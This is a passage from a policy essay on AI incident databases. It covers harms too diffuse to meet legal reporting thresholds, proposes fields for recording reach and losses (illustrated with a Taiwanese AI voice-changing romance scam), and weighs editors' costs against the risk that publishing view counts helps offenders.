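Wei and Heim explain that China's 2023 rules instead require AI providers to report "illegal content" to the government, so content can qualify without any evidence of injury or loss. Such a rule can cover widely seen material that the other three laws leave out, but what providers must report depends on what the state makes illegal, and the government could use the reports for censorship.

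### Widely seen harms below every threshold

Suppose ten million people watch an AI-made video that recommends honey for a health problem, and 1 in 1,000 of them, or 10,000 people, put off seeing a doctor for a week. Most will be fine, and if a few become seriously ill, nobody will be able to show which of them would have recovered with earlier treatment. California and New York law would not require anyone to report the video, and EU law probably wouldn't either.

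A fake recording that slightly lowers trust in a mayor would go unreported, as would chatbots that give millions of people slightly wrong information about voting. These harms have no obvious victim, and their effects show up only in statistics about large groups.

Serious harms can also fall below the American thresholds. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late 2025, or about 160,000 a day. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. But California's law would not require a report, because images like these do not cause 50 serious physical injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

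Adding a trigger such as "one million views" to these laws would be difficult because AI developers usually can't see what happens to an output after a user posts it, though platforms can. The EU's Digital Services Act already places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It could be extended to require them to publish a short record when an AI-made deceptive post passes a certain number of views, but they would first have to identify such posts reliably.

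Laws meant to punish companies may be a poor way to collect this information. Wei and Heim argue that reporting systems for learning and for accountability often need opposite designs, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer a report. A separate voluntary channel, like those US aviation authorities run for pilots and mechanics, would probably collect more reports of mild cases.

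### A record that allows reweighting

Databases don't have to choose a single weight for every incident. If each record contained the basic facts about scale, analysts could apply their own weights and see how much the results change. A useful record would have seven fields:

- views, with the date of the count and its source
- the number of different people reached
- the number of people harmed
- financial losses
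- severity for each type of harm
- what would probably have happened without AI
- the uncertainty in each figure

In September 2026, the OECD's monitor recorded a public summary of a case in which a Taiwanese gang used AI to change its members' voices and impersonate women in romance scams.

| Field | Entry for the Taiwanese romance scam |
|---|---|
| Views | Unknown; the scam relied on private contact |
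| People reached | At least the 20,000 victims; the number who didn't fall for it is unknown |
| People harmed | More than 20,000 defrauded; the gang also abused an unknown number of its own workers |
| Losses | More than NT$900 million, or roughly $30 million |
| Severity | Financial: about NT$45,000 ($1,500) per victim on average, distribution unknown. Abuse of workers: severe, but not caused by the AI |
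| Without AI | Unknown; the gang could have hired women to make the calls, at a higher cost |
| Uncertainty | Victims and losses are minimums; a language model wrote the summary from news reports |

The entry for the Taiwanese scam is incomplete, but it has enough detail to weight the case by money and number of victims. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a man in Washington who faced a $13,000 extortion scam involving a fake of his daughter's voice. Each case counts as one incident. The Taiwanese scam involved about 2,300 times as much money and more than 20,000 times as many victims, but its average loss was only about a ninth of $13,000.

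For a public post, the first field would be easier to fill in. The record for the AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro" could give 61,700 views on YouTube and name Science Feedback's October 2025 study as the source. If the record didn't date the view count, a later reader might compare it with the views another video had received after a year online.

Incident databases should record unknown values as unknown. If an editor enters zero when no loss has been reported, the average loss will be too low. Leaving those incidents out of the average could make it too high, because journalists are more likely to report the amount when it is large. When an editor has some evidence but no exact count, a range such as "10,000 to 100,000 views" is better than entering zero or leaving the incident out.

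### The cost to editors and the risk of helping offenders

If the extra fields took half an hour per incident, the 148 entries from May to July would have taken 74 hours, or about two weeks for one full-time editor. Filling them in for the roughly 1,700 existing entries would take about 850 hours. The OECD's monitor, with more than 300 incidents a month, would need at least 150 hours every month.

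Editors could complete the record for every incident that looks large and for a random sample of the rest. This would save time and keep estimates of the total reasonably accurate. Language models could also extract figures from the news reports for an editor to check. But neither method would supply figures that nobody has published, and Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even where reporting is mandatory.

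View counts are also easy to lose. The database added one of the Kosovo airport videos about half a year after it appeared, by which time a platform or the uploader could have deleted it. The web form could ask anyone submitting a public post for its view count and a screenshot, which would take a minute and preserve information an editor might never recover.

A more serious objection is that publishing reach could reward offenders. An independent count of five million views would give the people behind an influence campaign better proof of success than anything they could write themselves. Publishing it could also show imitators which methods work and prompt curious readers to look for the content.

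For public posts, this risk is probably small, because the operators and anyone else who finds the posts can already see the view counts. Databases can limit the remaining risk by leaving out links, giving ranges instead of exact counts, and waiting to publish until the campaign has ended. They could also report how many views seem to come from fake accounts, which would make some campaigns look less successful.

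Publishing how many people saw a fake nude could humiliate the victim again and lead more people to search for it. Databases should leave that number out of the public entry and share it only with researchers who agree to limit what they publish to totals that can't identify anyone.
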